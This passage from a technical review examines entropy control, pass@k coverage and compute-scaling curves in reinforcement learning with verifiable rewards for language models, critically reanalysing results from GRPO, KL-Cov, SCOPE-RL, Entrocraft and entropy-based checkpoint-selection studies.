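The estimate that Hao and colleagues tested has to infer logit changes from the advantages, and that step is probably the main source of its error. Yu and colleagues' predictions were accurate, but they used measured logit changes. The covariance can still explain why entropy usually declines, but it is not accurate enough to use for controlling a training run.

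### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues propose two methods for slowing the loss of entropy, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Both target the small share of tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for an open-source training library, reports that KL-Cov raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained about 15 points on each of two sets of competition problems. After entropy levelled off in the plain GRPO run, entropy in the KL-Cov run was more than ten times higher.

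Other groups have since used the two methods as baselines for their own methods. The averages below cover different benchmarks in each row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Tested by | Model | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
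| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.6 | not tested | 52.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | not tested | 48.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 67.8 | not tested | 68.3 |

When the other groups tested the methods, they changed scores by between −1.5 and +0.8 points. Changes that small may be mostly noise. When Wang and colleagues ran plain GRPO three times on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its score on one of the larger mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The 6.4-point gain is harder to dismiss as noise, but it comes from a much larger model than the other groups used.

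Cui and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs without entropy control, so their data are consistent with both KL-Cov's gains and Jin and colleagues' experiments. A developer who keeps the clipping limits, the number of updates and the dataset fixed can still fit the curve and use it to forecast.

The experiments show that the curve can't be used to estimate how much reward a model would lose by keeping some entropy. The curve in the first table implies that Jin and colleagues' model should lose 20 points of mathematics accuracy if it finishes at 0.309 nats instead of 0.018, but measured accuracy did not fall.

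### Entropy targets

If entropy can be kept without losing accuracy, a developer might want to decide in advance how much to keep. A fixed entropy bonus is poorly suited to this. In Jin and colleagues' runs, a bonus weight of 0.001 slowed the collapse in entropy, while a weight of 0.002 made entropy rise in the later stages. Methods that measure entropy during training and correct it are much better at reaching a target.

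Models that reach the target entropy can still differ in accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained four models that ended with entropy close to 0.2 nats, using an entropy bonus, KL-Cov, Clip-Cov and their own method, which reduces the weight on above-average responses when entropy is too low. Their average mathematics scores were 43.1%, 43.5%, 45.0% and 45.7%, respectively. Each method changes which responses the model learns from, which can affect accuracy regardless of entropy, so none of these experiments changes entropy alone.

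Wang and colleagues' method, SCOPE-RL, adds a few extra correct responses to each batch. When entropy is below the target, it samples them at a temperature above 1, so unlikely tokens appear in them more often, and training then makes those tokens more likely. When entropy is above the target, it samples them at a temperature below 1. The effect depends on treating these responses as if the model had produced them at its normal temperature. When Wang and colleagues corrected for the difference in temperature, entropy declined again.

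With an entropy target of 0.5 nats, average entropy rose from 0.31 in the first pass through the data to 0.43 in the fourth, while under plain GRPO it fell from 0.19 to 0.12. The model trained with the target also solved more problems. By the fourth pass, it failed every attempt on 32% of training prompts, compared with 40% for GRPO.

The method keeps 64 extra correct responses for every 4,096 ordinary ones, or 1.6%. The model has to generate more than 64 to get them, because some of its answers are wrong. If it gets 40% right, it needs about 160 attempts, or 4% of the batch. SCOPE-RL also needs problems that the model can already solve fairly often, and Wang and colleagues generally start from a success rate above 30%.

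Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four entropy targets. Average accuracy was 53.0% at 0.25 nats, 54.8% at 0.5, 53.5% at 0.75 and 53.1% at 1.0, compared with 51.6% for plain GRPO. They conclude that a moderate level of entropy is best. The evidence for a peak is thin, though, since they trained only once per target, and excluding one benchmark, AIME 2025, shrinks the lead at 0.5 nats over the next-best target from 1.4 points to 0.9. The more informative result is that accuracy varied by less than 2 points over a fourfold range of targets.

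### Entropy schedules

*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* schedules entropy over the course of training. When entropy is too low, its method, Entrocraft, raises it by discarding the above-average responses and training on the rest. It discards the below-average ones instead when entropy is too high.

A Purdue University team compared a fixed entropy target of 0.5 nats with two schedules that lowered the target from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2. The fixed target worked for about 200,000 training problems, after which entropy swung sharply and accuracy dropped. Under both declining schedules, the model kept improving up to 400,000 problems, and a straight-line decline did slightly better than a curved one.

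Entrocraft's fixed entropy target failed because the method raises entropy by training on wrong answers, and an accurate model produces few of them. At 90% accuracy, a group of eight responses contains fewer than one wrong answer on average. The declining schedule helps because it requires fewer of these entropy-raising steps late in training. This doesn't show that entropy should decline gradually in general, since a method that raises entropy in another way might hold a fixed level for longer. SCOPE-RL, which uses correct answers, might do this, but its longest run covered only about 174,000 prompts and ended before the point where Entrocraft's fixed target failed.

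With the straight-line schedule, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 79.9% on a standard mathematics benchmark after 400,000 problems, against 76.6% for GRPO. On AIME 2025 it reached 16.2%, against 9.4%. GRPO had barely improved since the first 100,000 problems. In shorter runs, the average gain over GRPO shrank with model size, from 6.3 points at 4 billion parameters to 1.9 at 8 billion and 1.2 at 14 billion. Cui and colleagues saw the opposite pattern, with bigger gains for the bigger model, so it is hard to predict how either method would perform on models larger than those tested.

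### When entropy grows out of control

Methods that prevent collapse can also raise entropy too far. Wang and colleagues tried a version of SCOPE-RL that added wrong responses instead of correct ones. Entropy rose from 0.5 nats at step 50 to 5.2 at step 150 and 7.2 at step 250. An even choice among more than 1,300 tokens has an entropy of about 7.2 nats. This version scored 49.7%, about 2 points below plain GRPO.

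Simpler remedies also reduced accuracy when applied too strongly. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 barely changed average accuracy, but a weight of 0.05 lowered it by 4.4 points. Raising the upper clipping limit to 30% did no harm, but raising it to 50% lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Chen and colleagues removed clipping altogether while training an 8-billion-parameter model on coin-flip rewards. Its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then fell sharply around step 150 when the updates became too large.

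Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, studied a milder version of the problem. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a looser upper clipping limit, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. Accuracy kept improving for a while, then levelled off as entropy stayed high and erratic. Most of the entropy growth came from below-average responses.

The tokens the model was least sure about also changed. Early in the run, they included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often mark a change of direction in its reasoning. By step 80, they were mostly stock connectives such as "so" and "let". A developer watching only the entropy curve would have thought the model was still exploring many approaches.

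Wu and colleagues' remedy is to compare each reward with a chosen quantile of the group's rewards instead of the mean. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the model then learns only from its correct answers on hard problems and only from its wrong answers on easy ones. Learning from correct answers tends to lower entropy and learning from wrong ones tends to raise it, so the method pushes entropy in both directions. Entropy stayed steady and accuracy kept rising, even though about 80% of responses no longer contributed to training.

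Clip-Cov can fail badly in long runs. In the Purdue experiments, its entropy eventually exploded, and accuracy on the standard mathematics benchmark fell from 79.7% after 300,000 problems to 77.5% after 400,000. Yu and colleagues saw a far worse failure in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 training steps and never recovered. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format dropped from 95% to 1%. With nearly every response wrong, GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov seldom found any tokens to act on. Response length and the share of properly finished answers are easy to record and worth tracking alongside entropy when using any of these methods.

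## Single-attempt accuracy, coverage and training compute

A useful kind of diversity for a problem-solving model is having at least one success among many attempts. Pass@k at large k, which researchers often call coverage, measures this directly.

Suppose a starting model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.1. After training, it solves six of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four.

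| | Starting model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@1 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Pass@8 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Pass@9 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Pass@64 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The tuned model is more than five times as accurate on a single attempt, but the starting model overtakes it at nine attempts.

The same reward was possible without this loss. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) on every problem, which raises pass@k for every k. With β at 0.42, all ten success rates would rise from 0.1 to 0.54, which matches the pass@1 in the table, and pass@64 would still be 1.00.

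Real training can't adjust the model's responses to each problem separately. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 92% chance of containing no correct one. Such a group gives GRPO no learning signal, but updates from other problems still change how the model answers this one.

### The evidence from 2025

Much of the dispute over coverage goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, it tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME 2024). It also tested two code models on programming benchmarks and a vision-language model on mathematics problems with images.

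The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the team read the starting model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25.

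Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its coverage, measured by pass@k, improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve.

They also followed one GRPO run that trained on 2,000 mathematics problems, using 821 others from the same collection as a test.

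| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, the model gained 14.9 points of test accuracy and lost 0.8 points of coverage. In the last 150, it gained 1.2 points of accuracy and lost 2.7 points of coverage. Stopping at step 150 would have kept most of the accuracy gain and nearly all the coverage. The training reward was still climbing quickly at that point, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop.

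By step 450, the run had gone through its training problems about 29 times, so the late loss may come more from repetition than from reinforcement learning itself. Yue and colleagues also compared GRPO at step 150 with five other algorithms. Pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7% across the six, and three were slightly above the starting model.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. The model came to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. With another 256 attempts, the starting model would probably have solved a few of the problems it had failed, so the count of new successes overstates what training added.

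### Are the crossings real?

Pass@k is noisy at large k because it depends on a few problems that a model solves only once or twice in hundreds of attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested nine public models with a method that accounts for uncertainty along the whole pass@k curve. It found statistical support for only one crossing, and that support disappeared after a correction for testing many models.

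Four of the nine were Qwen and Llama models that Yue and colleagues had used. The coverage curves of all four visibly crossed those of their starting models, at between 25 and 74 attempts, and the three Qwen models were about 2 points behind their starting models at 128 attempts. This looks more like a small loss than no loss, but 1,000 problems are too few to establish it.

The limit on response length can also hide a crossing. A response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong, and starting models are cut off more often. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 31% of one starting model's responses were cut off, compared with 12% for its tuned version, and no crossing appeared. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the same pair had a statistically clear crossing.

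Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8 and 11 points at one attempt and lost about 2 points at 128 attempts. The two with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. The models also differed in training recipe, so size may not explain the difference.

In the cleanest comparison, Yang trained five versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, four with GRPO and one on written solutions, then tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. The GRPO versions fell behind the starting model at about 200 attempts. At 4,096, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the starting model, while the version trained on written solutions solved 24 more.

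GRPO's coverage losses at 4,096 attempts are too small to be statistically clear, although one version's loss was clear with fewer attempts. The model trained on written solutions gained only about half as much single-attempt accuracy as GRPO, so the comparison doesn't show which method would keep more coverage at equal accuracy.

RLVR with GRPO made some hard problems easier for the model and others harder. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the tuned 1.5-billion-parameter models solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the problems it could no longer solve, it usually finished its response properly but kept giving the same wrong answer.

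Yang attributes the late loss to the 2% to 3% of problems that the starting model solved and the tuned model never did, and notes that the crossings vanish when these problems are excluded. But at the largest k they must vanish, because excluding every lost problem leaves only ties and gains. Repeated sampling gives better evidence, since for one tuned model, 13 of 22 lost problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

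### How training selects strategies

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of why training on some problems can raise or lower success on others. In this theory, a language model first chooses a strategy, such as exhaustive search or an algebraic shortcut, and then carries it out. Training on a problem makes the strategies that work there more likely, and this effect spreads to other problems to the extent that the language model's internal representations of them are similar.

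For a new problem, let M be the set of strategies that would solve it. Let S be the set of strategies with the most support from the training problems, weighted by similarity. After long training with a vanishingly small KL penalty, the model uses only strategies in S and keeps their original relative probabilities. If it carries out every valid strategy correctly, its success rate becomes

p_new = π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S),

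where π₀ is the starting model's probability of choosing a strategy in the set.

Suppose the starting model uses strategy A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and only C solves the problem. Pass@64 is then 0.47.

- If training supports B and C equally, C's probability rises to 0.01/0.10, or 10%, and pass@64 rises to almost 1.
- If training supports A and B equally, C disappears and pass@64 falls to 0.

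In both cases, training only reweights strategies the model already had, so a rise in coverage does not prove that the model learned a new strategy.

Cheng and colleagues prove conditions for each outcome across a benchmark. For example, take a budget of 1,024 attempts:

- Coverage falls by more than 5 points if training removes every valid strategy on at least 10% of problems, and at most 2.5% of problems had starting success rates below 0.36%.
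- Coverage rises by more than 2.5 points if at least 10% of problems had starting success rates below 0.024%, and at most 2.5% have rates below 0.36% after training.

Coverage therefore depends mainly on problems with success rates near or below one in k. It can grow most when there are many problems the starting model almost never solves, and it is most at risk of falling when the starting model already solves nearly every problem occasionally.

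*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves that if the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average reward, any update that raises pass@1 must lower pass@k below the starting model's at some large k. The pass@k curves need not cross if these problems also have a well-rewarded backup strategy. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the sharpening caused by training on a limited number of samples helps on easy problems but can commit the model to a wrong answer on borderline ones.

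To look for changes in strategy, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to label the methods in 16 responses to each of 240 questions, before and after training. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the tuned model's responses used a method that did not appear in the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. Many of these methods may not be new, because a method that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

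The theory explains well why coverage can rise or fall, but developers can't yet use it to predict which will happen. They would need to know every strategy that works on each test problem and how strongly the training problems support each one, and nobody has measured this for a real model.

### Where coverage shrank and where it grew

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, and trained a second Qwen version with 5,000 coding problems added. They sampled 1,024 responses per problem on six benchmarks. Coverage fell in 11 of the 18 comparisons with the starting models and rose in the other 7.

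| Model and training data | Benchmark | Pass@1 before and after | Pass@1,024 before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, mathematics | AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, mathematics | AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Gemma, mathematics | AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Qwen, mathematics | CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| Qwen, mathematics and code | CodeContests | 19.7% → 31.6% | 63.1% → 60.5% |
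| Qwen, mathematics | BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma, mathematics | BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

The change in pass@1 doesn't predict the change in coverage. Qwen's pass@1 roughly doubled on both AIME sets, but its coverage fell on one and rose on the other. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that both starting models rarely solved, Gemma's pass@1 fell while its coverage nearly doubled.

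Some of these differences depend on very few problems. Each of Qwen's two changes comes from just two of the 30 problems in an AIME set. On AIME 2024, the starting model had solved one of the two lost problems in three of 1,024 attempts and the other in one. Cheng and colleagues tested these changes and found no statistically clear change on either set.

One of the six benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, is a poor measure of coverage because its questions have four answer choices, so random guessing would give a pass@16 of 99%. On the other five benchmarks, coverage fell in 9 comparisons and rose in 6.

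The CodeContests results are more informative because they cover 377 problems. Adding coding problems to the training data raised pass@1 by another 6 points, but this version lost 22 problems that the starting model had solved and gained 12 that it had not. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight.

Some of the lost problems had not been near the limit of the model's ability. One was to compute the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The starting model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the numbers first. After training on mathematics and code, every program the model wrote for it was too slow.

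### Predicting reward from compute

Developers also fit curves to reward as a function of the computing power spent on training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B].

R is the average pass rate on held-out problems, C is compute, and R₀ is the starting model's pass rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

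The researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out the earliest part. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. The fitted curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000.

This is a stronger forecast than the exponential fit of accuracy to entropy, because a developer knows in advance how much compute training will use but not what the entropy will be.

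Several groups used a simpler form in 2026:

R = R₀ + s log(C/C_ref),

where s is a fitted slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line equals R₀. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive it as an approximation to the sigmoid, for runs too short to show where reward levels off. Every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount of reward.

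The sigmoid and a straight line in log compute are hard to tell apart over a short range. If B is 1 and the line matches the sigmoid's height and slope at C_mid, then at twice that compute the sigmoid gives 66.7% of the total gain and the line gives 67.3%. At ten times C_mid, the sigmoid gives 91% and the line gives 108%.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both forms to their Qwen runs up to step 200 and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They report an R² above 0.99 on average. This must refer to scores averaged over benchmarks, because R² for the individual benchmark fits ranged from about 0.85 to 0.99.

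Predictions for mathematics and the average score were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicts. The fits up to step 200 gave little indication of whether a run would level off.

The fitted ceilings are even less reliable. For the run with added code, the estimated ceiling on the LiveCodeBench benchmark was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. The model had already reached 36.7% at step 200, so the remaining gain would be 11.8 percentage points by the first estimate and 1.3 by the second.

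Cheng and colleagues also derive both curves from their theory of strategy selection, in a simplified case with one training problem. In this derivation, the curves are approximations over a limited range, and the fitted ceiling need not be the true limit. The derivation therefore supports short extrapolations but not predictions of a run's final results.

### Can these curves forecast coverage?

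None of these groups fitted a curve that predicts coverage from training compute. A reward curve alone can't predict coverage, because in the ten-problem example a pass@1 of 0.54 is compatible with a pass@64 of 0.60 or 1.00.

In practice, reward can rise while coverage stalls or falls. Shen and colleagues trained chess models of up to 1 billion parameters to solve puzzles, and pass@1 kept rising with more reinforcement learning. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Using the compute for pretraining, the initial training on chess games, often raised pass@16 more. In a long GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, test accuracy was also still rising as pass@256 fell.

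Replacing pass@1 with pass@k in the sigmoid wouldn't always work either, because a sigmoid can only rise or only fall. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 96.2% to 97.2% by step 150, then fell to 95.4% by step 450. These changes are only a few problems, but a sigmoid fitted to the early rise would not have predicted the later fall.

A different kind of curve predicts how a trained model's coverage grows with the number of attempts, k. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if the density of per-problem success rates near zero follows a power law with exponent b − 1, the share of unsolved problems shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) at large k. Halving that share takes twice as many attempts when b is 1 and four times as many when b is 0.5.

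This formula needs accurate information about very hard problems, which a modest number of attempts can't provide. Problems with success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both usually go unsolved in 256 attempts, but the chances of solving them at least once in 4,096 attempts are 98% and 4%, respectively. When Yang used 256 attempts per problem to predict coverage at 4,096, the central forecast had the wrong sign for one of the GRPO versions and for the model trained on written solutions.

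For now, a developer who cares about coverage has to measure it at several points during training, at the number of attempts that matters. Beyond that number, adding problems helps more than adding attempts. In Yang's simulations of one model pair, a test using about a million responses had an 88% chance of detecting the loss of coverage with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per problem from each model, but only a 49% chance with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts.

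## Forecasting collapse in code models before reinforcement learning

A developer who measures coverage during a run can detect a problem only after part of the run is complete. The exponential fit of accuracy to entropy on coding tasks has the same drawback, because its constants come from the run itself. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tried to forecast problems from the model's entropy before reinforcement learning begins.

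Developers usually begin with supervised training on worked solutions, then apply reinforcement learning. They tend to start reinforcement learning from the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) with the highest pass@1. Aphale and Liu tested this practice on two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. They trained each on 5,000 programming problems for 1.0 to 5.8 epochs (passes through the data). They then trained every checkpoint with the same 400 steps of GRPO, using eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty.

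The table gives averages over three random seeds. The last column shows the highest pass@10 during reinforcement learning, measured every 50 steps on 40 short Python problems with 20 attempts each.

| Model | Epochs | Entropy before (nats) | Pass@1 before | Peak pass@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| Qwen | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| Qwen | 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
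| Qwen | 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| Qwen | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek | 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 |
| DeepSeek | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

For Qwen, the checkpoint with the best pass@1 was the worst place to start. For DeepSeek, the choice hardly mattered.

The size of the Qwen effect is in doubt. Aphale and Liu also tested the models with 128 attempts per problem, and there the 1.0-epoch model had a pass@10 of 0.597 after reinforcement learning and the 5.8-epoch model 0.553, a gap of 0.044 instead of 0.325. The extra attempts can't explain the smaller gap, because the estimate of pass@10 is unbiased with either 20 attempts or 128. The 5.8-epoch model's 0.553 is even higher than its supposed peak of 0.481, so the two evaluations probably differed in some other way. In the 128-attempt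 test, all five Qwen checkpoints also had a lower pass@10 after reinforcement learning than before it, including the ones that look healthy in the table.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

Aphale and Liu's explanation starts from the groups in which every attempt fails, since these give GRPO no learning signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of g attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^g. (Groups in which every attempt succeeds are equally useless, but they are very rare when p is small.)

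| Group size g | Success rate at which half of groups fail completely | Share failing completely at p = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.159 | 92% |
| 8 | 0.083 | 85% |
| 16 | 0.042 | 72% |
| 32 | 0.021 | 52% |

The critical success rate in the middle column is roughly 0.69/g, where g is the group size, so doubling the group size only halves it. In one 5.8-epoch Qwen run, pass@1 fell to 0.085 by step 50 and 0.020 by step 200, when about 85% of groups would have carried no signal. At DeepSeek's lowest starting pass@1, 0.351, about 3% of groups would carry no signal.

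The share of groups with no correct attempt changes gradually around the critical rate. With groups of eight, it is 43% at p = 0.10 and 61% at p = 0.06. Larger groups are also more useful than they appear in the table. When successes are rare, nearly every correct attempt is grouped with wrong ones and so provides a signal, and 1,000 attempts at p = 0.02 contain about 20 correct ones whatever the group size.

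The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using a model's average pass@1 for p can be badly misleading. If every problem is equally hard, an average of 0.187 means that 19% of groups have no successes. If the model fails every attempt on half the problems and solves the rest 37.4% of the time, the average is the same but the share is 51%. Aphale and Liu also took p from the 40 test problems, not from the training problems that supply the signal. GRPO already scores every attempt, so a developer can count the groups with no successes instead of using the formula.

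All-fail groups can explain why a collapsed run doesn't recover, but not why it collapses. When every sample in a group fails, the group provides no training signal and doesn't change the policy. The 5.8-epoch Qwen model also has a higher pass@1 than the 1.0-epoch one, so if every problem were equally hard, it would start with fewer all-fail groups (19% against 27%).

Aphale and Liu fill this gap by suggesting that low entropy makes the eight attempts nearly identical. But if a model always gave the same answer to a given problem, its pass@10 would equal its pass@1. At step 200 of the collapsed run, pass@10 was 0.176, almost nine times pass@1. The highest pass@10 possible with a pass@1 of 0.020 is 0.183, which requires a 2% success rate on every problem. So the Qwen model was failing almost every attempt on almost every problem, with occasional successes. A fault that ruins most responses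 regardless of the problem, such as the formatting breakdown that Yu and colleagues saw with Clip-Cov, could produce this pattern.

### The two warnings

Aphale and Liu propose two rules:

- Before reinforcement learning, reject a checkpoint whose entropy is below 0.18 nats.
- During it, stop the run if entropy has dropped by more than half between steps 10 and 150. This saves 62.5% of the steps.

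Aphale and Liu measured the entropy of only the first token of the response. They averaged it over 40 problems for the starting threshold and took the lowest value among five problems for the drop. Their numbers therefore don't apply to the policy entropy in an ordinary training log.

They set the thresholds using one of the three seeds. The table shows how the rules work on the same runs.

| Epochs | Entropy before | Below 0.18? | Drop by step 150 | Above 50%? | Peak pass@10, three-seed average |
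| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.249 | no | 24% | no | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | yes | 44% | no | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | yes | 56% | yes | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | no | 28% | no | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | yes | 64% | yes | 0.481 |

The rules fail even on some of the runs used to set their thresholds. The 3.8-epoch checkpoint passes both tests but has the second-worst result. The 1.9-epoch checkpoint fails the starting test but has the second-best result, and it came first in the 128-attempt evaluation, at 0.643. In their conference slides, Aphale and Liu credit the method with picking this checkpoint, for a gain of 0.090 over the 5.8-epoch one, but it fails the entropy threshold. A developer using entropy to choose would have picked the 1.0-epoch checkpoint and gained 0.044.

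DeepSeek is the only model used to test the thresholds that wasn't also used to set them. Its average entropy stayed above 0.18 at every depth, and none of its checkpoints collapsed. But at 5.8 epochs the average was 0.185 and the highest and lowest seeds were 0.044 apart, so at least one seed must have been at about 0.17 or below. The rule would have rejected that seed's checkpoint even though it didn't collapse.

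The slides also include the claim that entropy "beats" pass@1 as a predictor. Across the 15 Qwen runs, the rank correlation with peak pass@10 was +0.69 for starting entropy and −0.75 for pass@1, so pass@1 was a slightly stronger predictor, in the opposite direction. Both may mostly reflect the length of supervised training. The number of epochs, which a developer knows without measuring anything, ranks the five average results perfectly, while entropy wrongly places the 3.8-epoch checkpoint second. Entropy might be more useful for comparing models with different training data, where epoch counts aren't directly comparable, but Aphale and Liu varied only the length of training.

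Entropy at step 10 was a better predictor, with a correlation of +0.82, and can be measured after only 2.5% of the run. The drop measured at step 150 had a weaker correlation of −0.69.

The result hardest to reconcile with both the warnings and the mechanism comes from an attempt to rescue the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint. Aphale and Liu applied label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on every token. This gave the checkpoint the highest starting entropy in the study and raised its pass@1 to 0.600, a success rate at which hardly any groups should lack a signal. Yet its pass@10 never rose above 0.214 during reinforcement learning, the lowest peak of all. Aphale and Liu argue that smoothing moves probability to useless tokens, but that should have lowered pass@1, which instead tripled. They ran this test with one seed. A KL penalty, also tested with one seed and at one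 strength, lowered the peak for both the 1.0-epoch and 5.8-epoch checkpoints.

### What other groups found

No other group seems to have tested the 0.18 and 50% thresholds on new models, but several have tested, mostly in mathematics, the broader idea that supervised training can go on too long.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran by far the largest test, using more than a million GPU-hours, in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They varied the amount of data, the number of epochs and the choice of examples, then applied GRPO and measured average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives rank correlations between that final score and the measures available before GRPO. Held-out loss is the model's average error in predicting worked solutions it didn't train on.

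| What varied | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of data and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not applicable | 0.98 |

Pass@1 before reinforcement learning correlates positively with performance after it in Kang and colleagues' models, but negatively in Aphale and Liu's Qwen models. This is probably because some of Kang and colleagues' models were trained on more distinct examples, which helps in both stages, whereas longer training in the Qwen experiment only repeated the same 5,000 problems. When Kang and colleagues repeated the same data for eight epochs instead of two, scores were also higher before reinforcement learning but lower after it. *Good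 SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* also reports such reversals.

Kang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to half of their models and used it to forecast the other half, which gives much better evidence than choosing and judging thresholds on the same runs. For Llama models trained with different amounts of data and numbers of epochs, pass@1 explained 57% of the variation in the final score, held-out loss 88% and pass@64 87%. They didn't test entropy, so the two approaches still need a direct comparison. In the Qwen experiment, pass@64 had a correlation of +0.57 with the peak, but it varied by only 3.5 percentage points, or about one and a half of the 40 problems.

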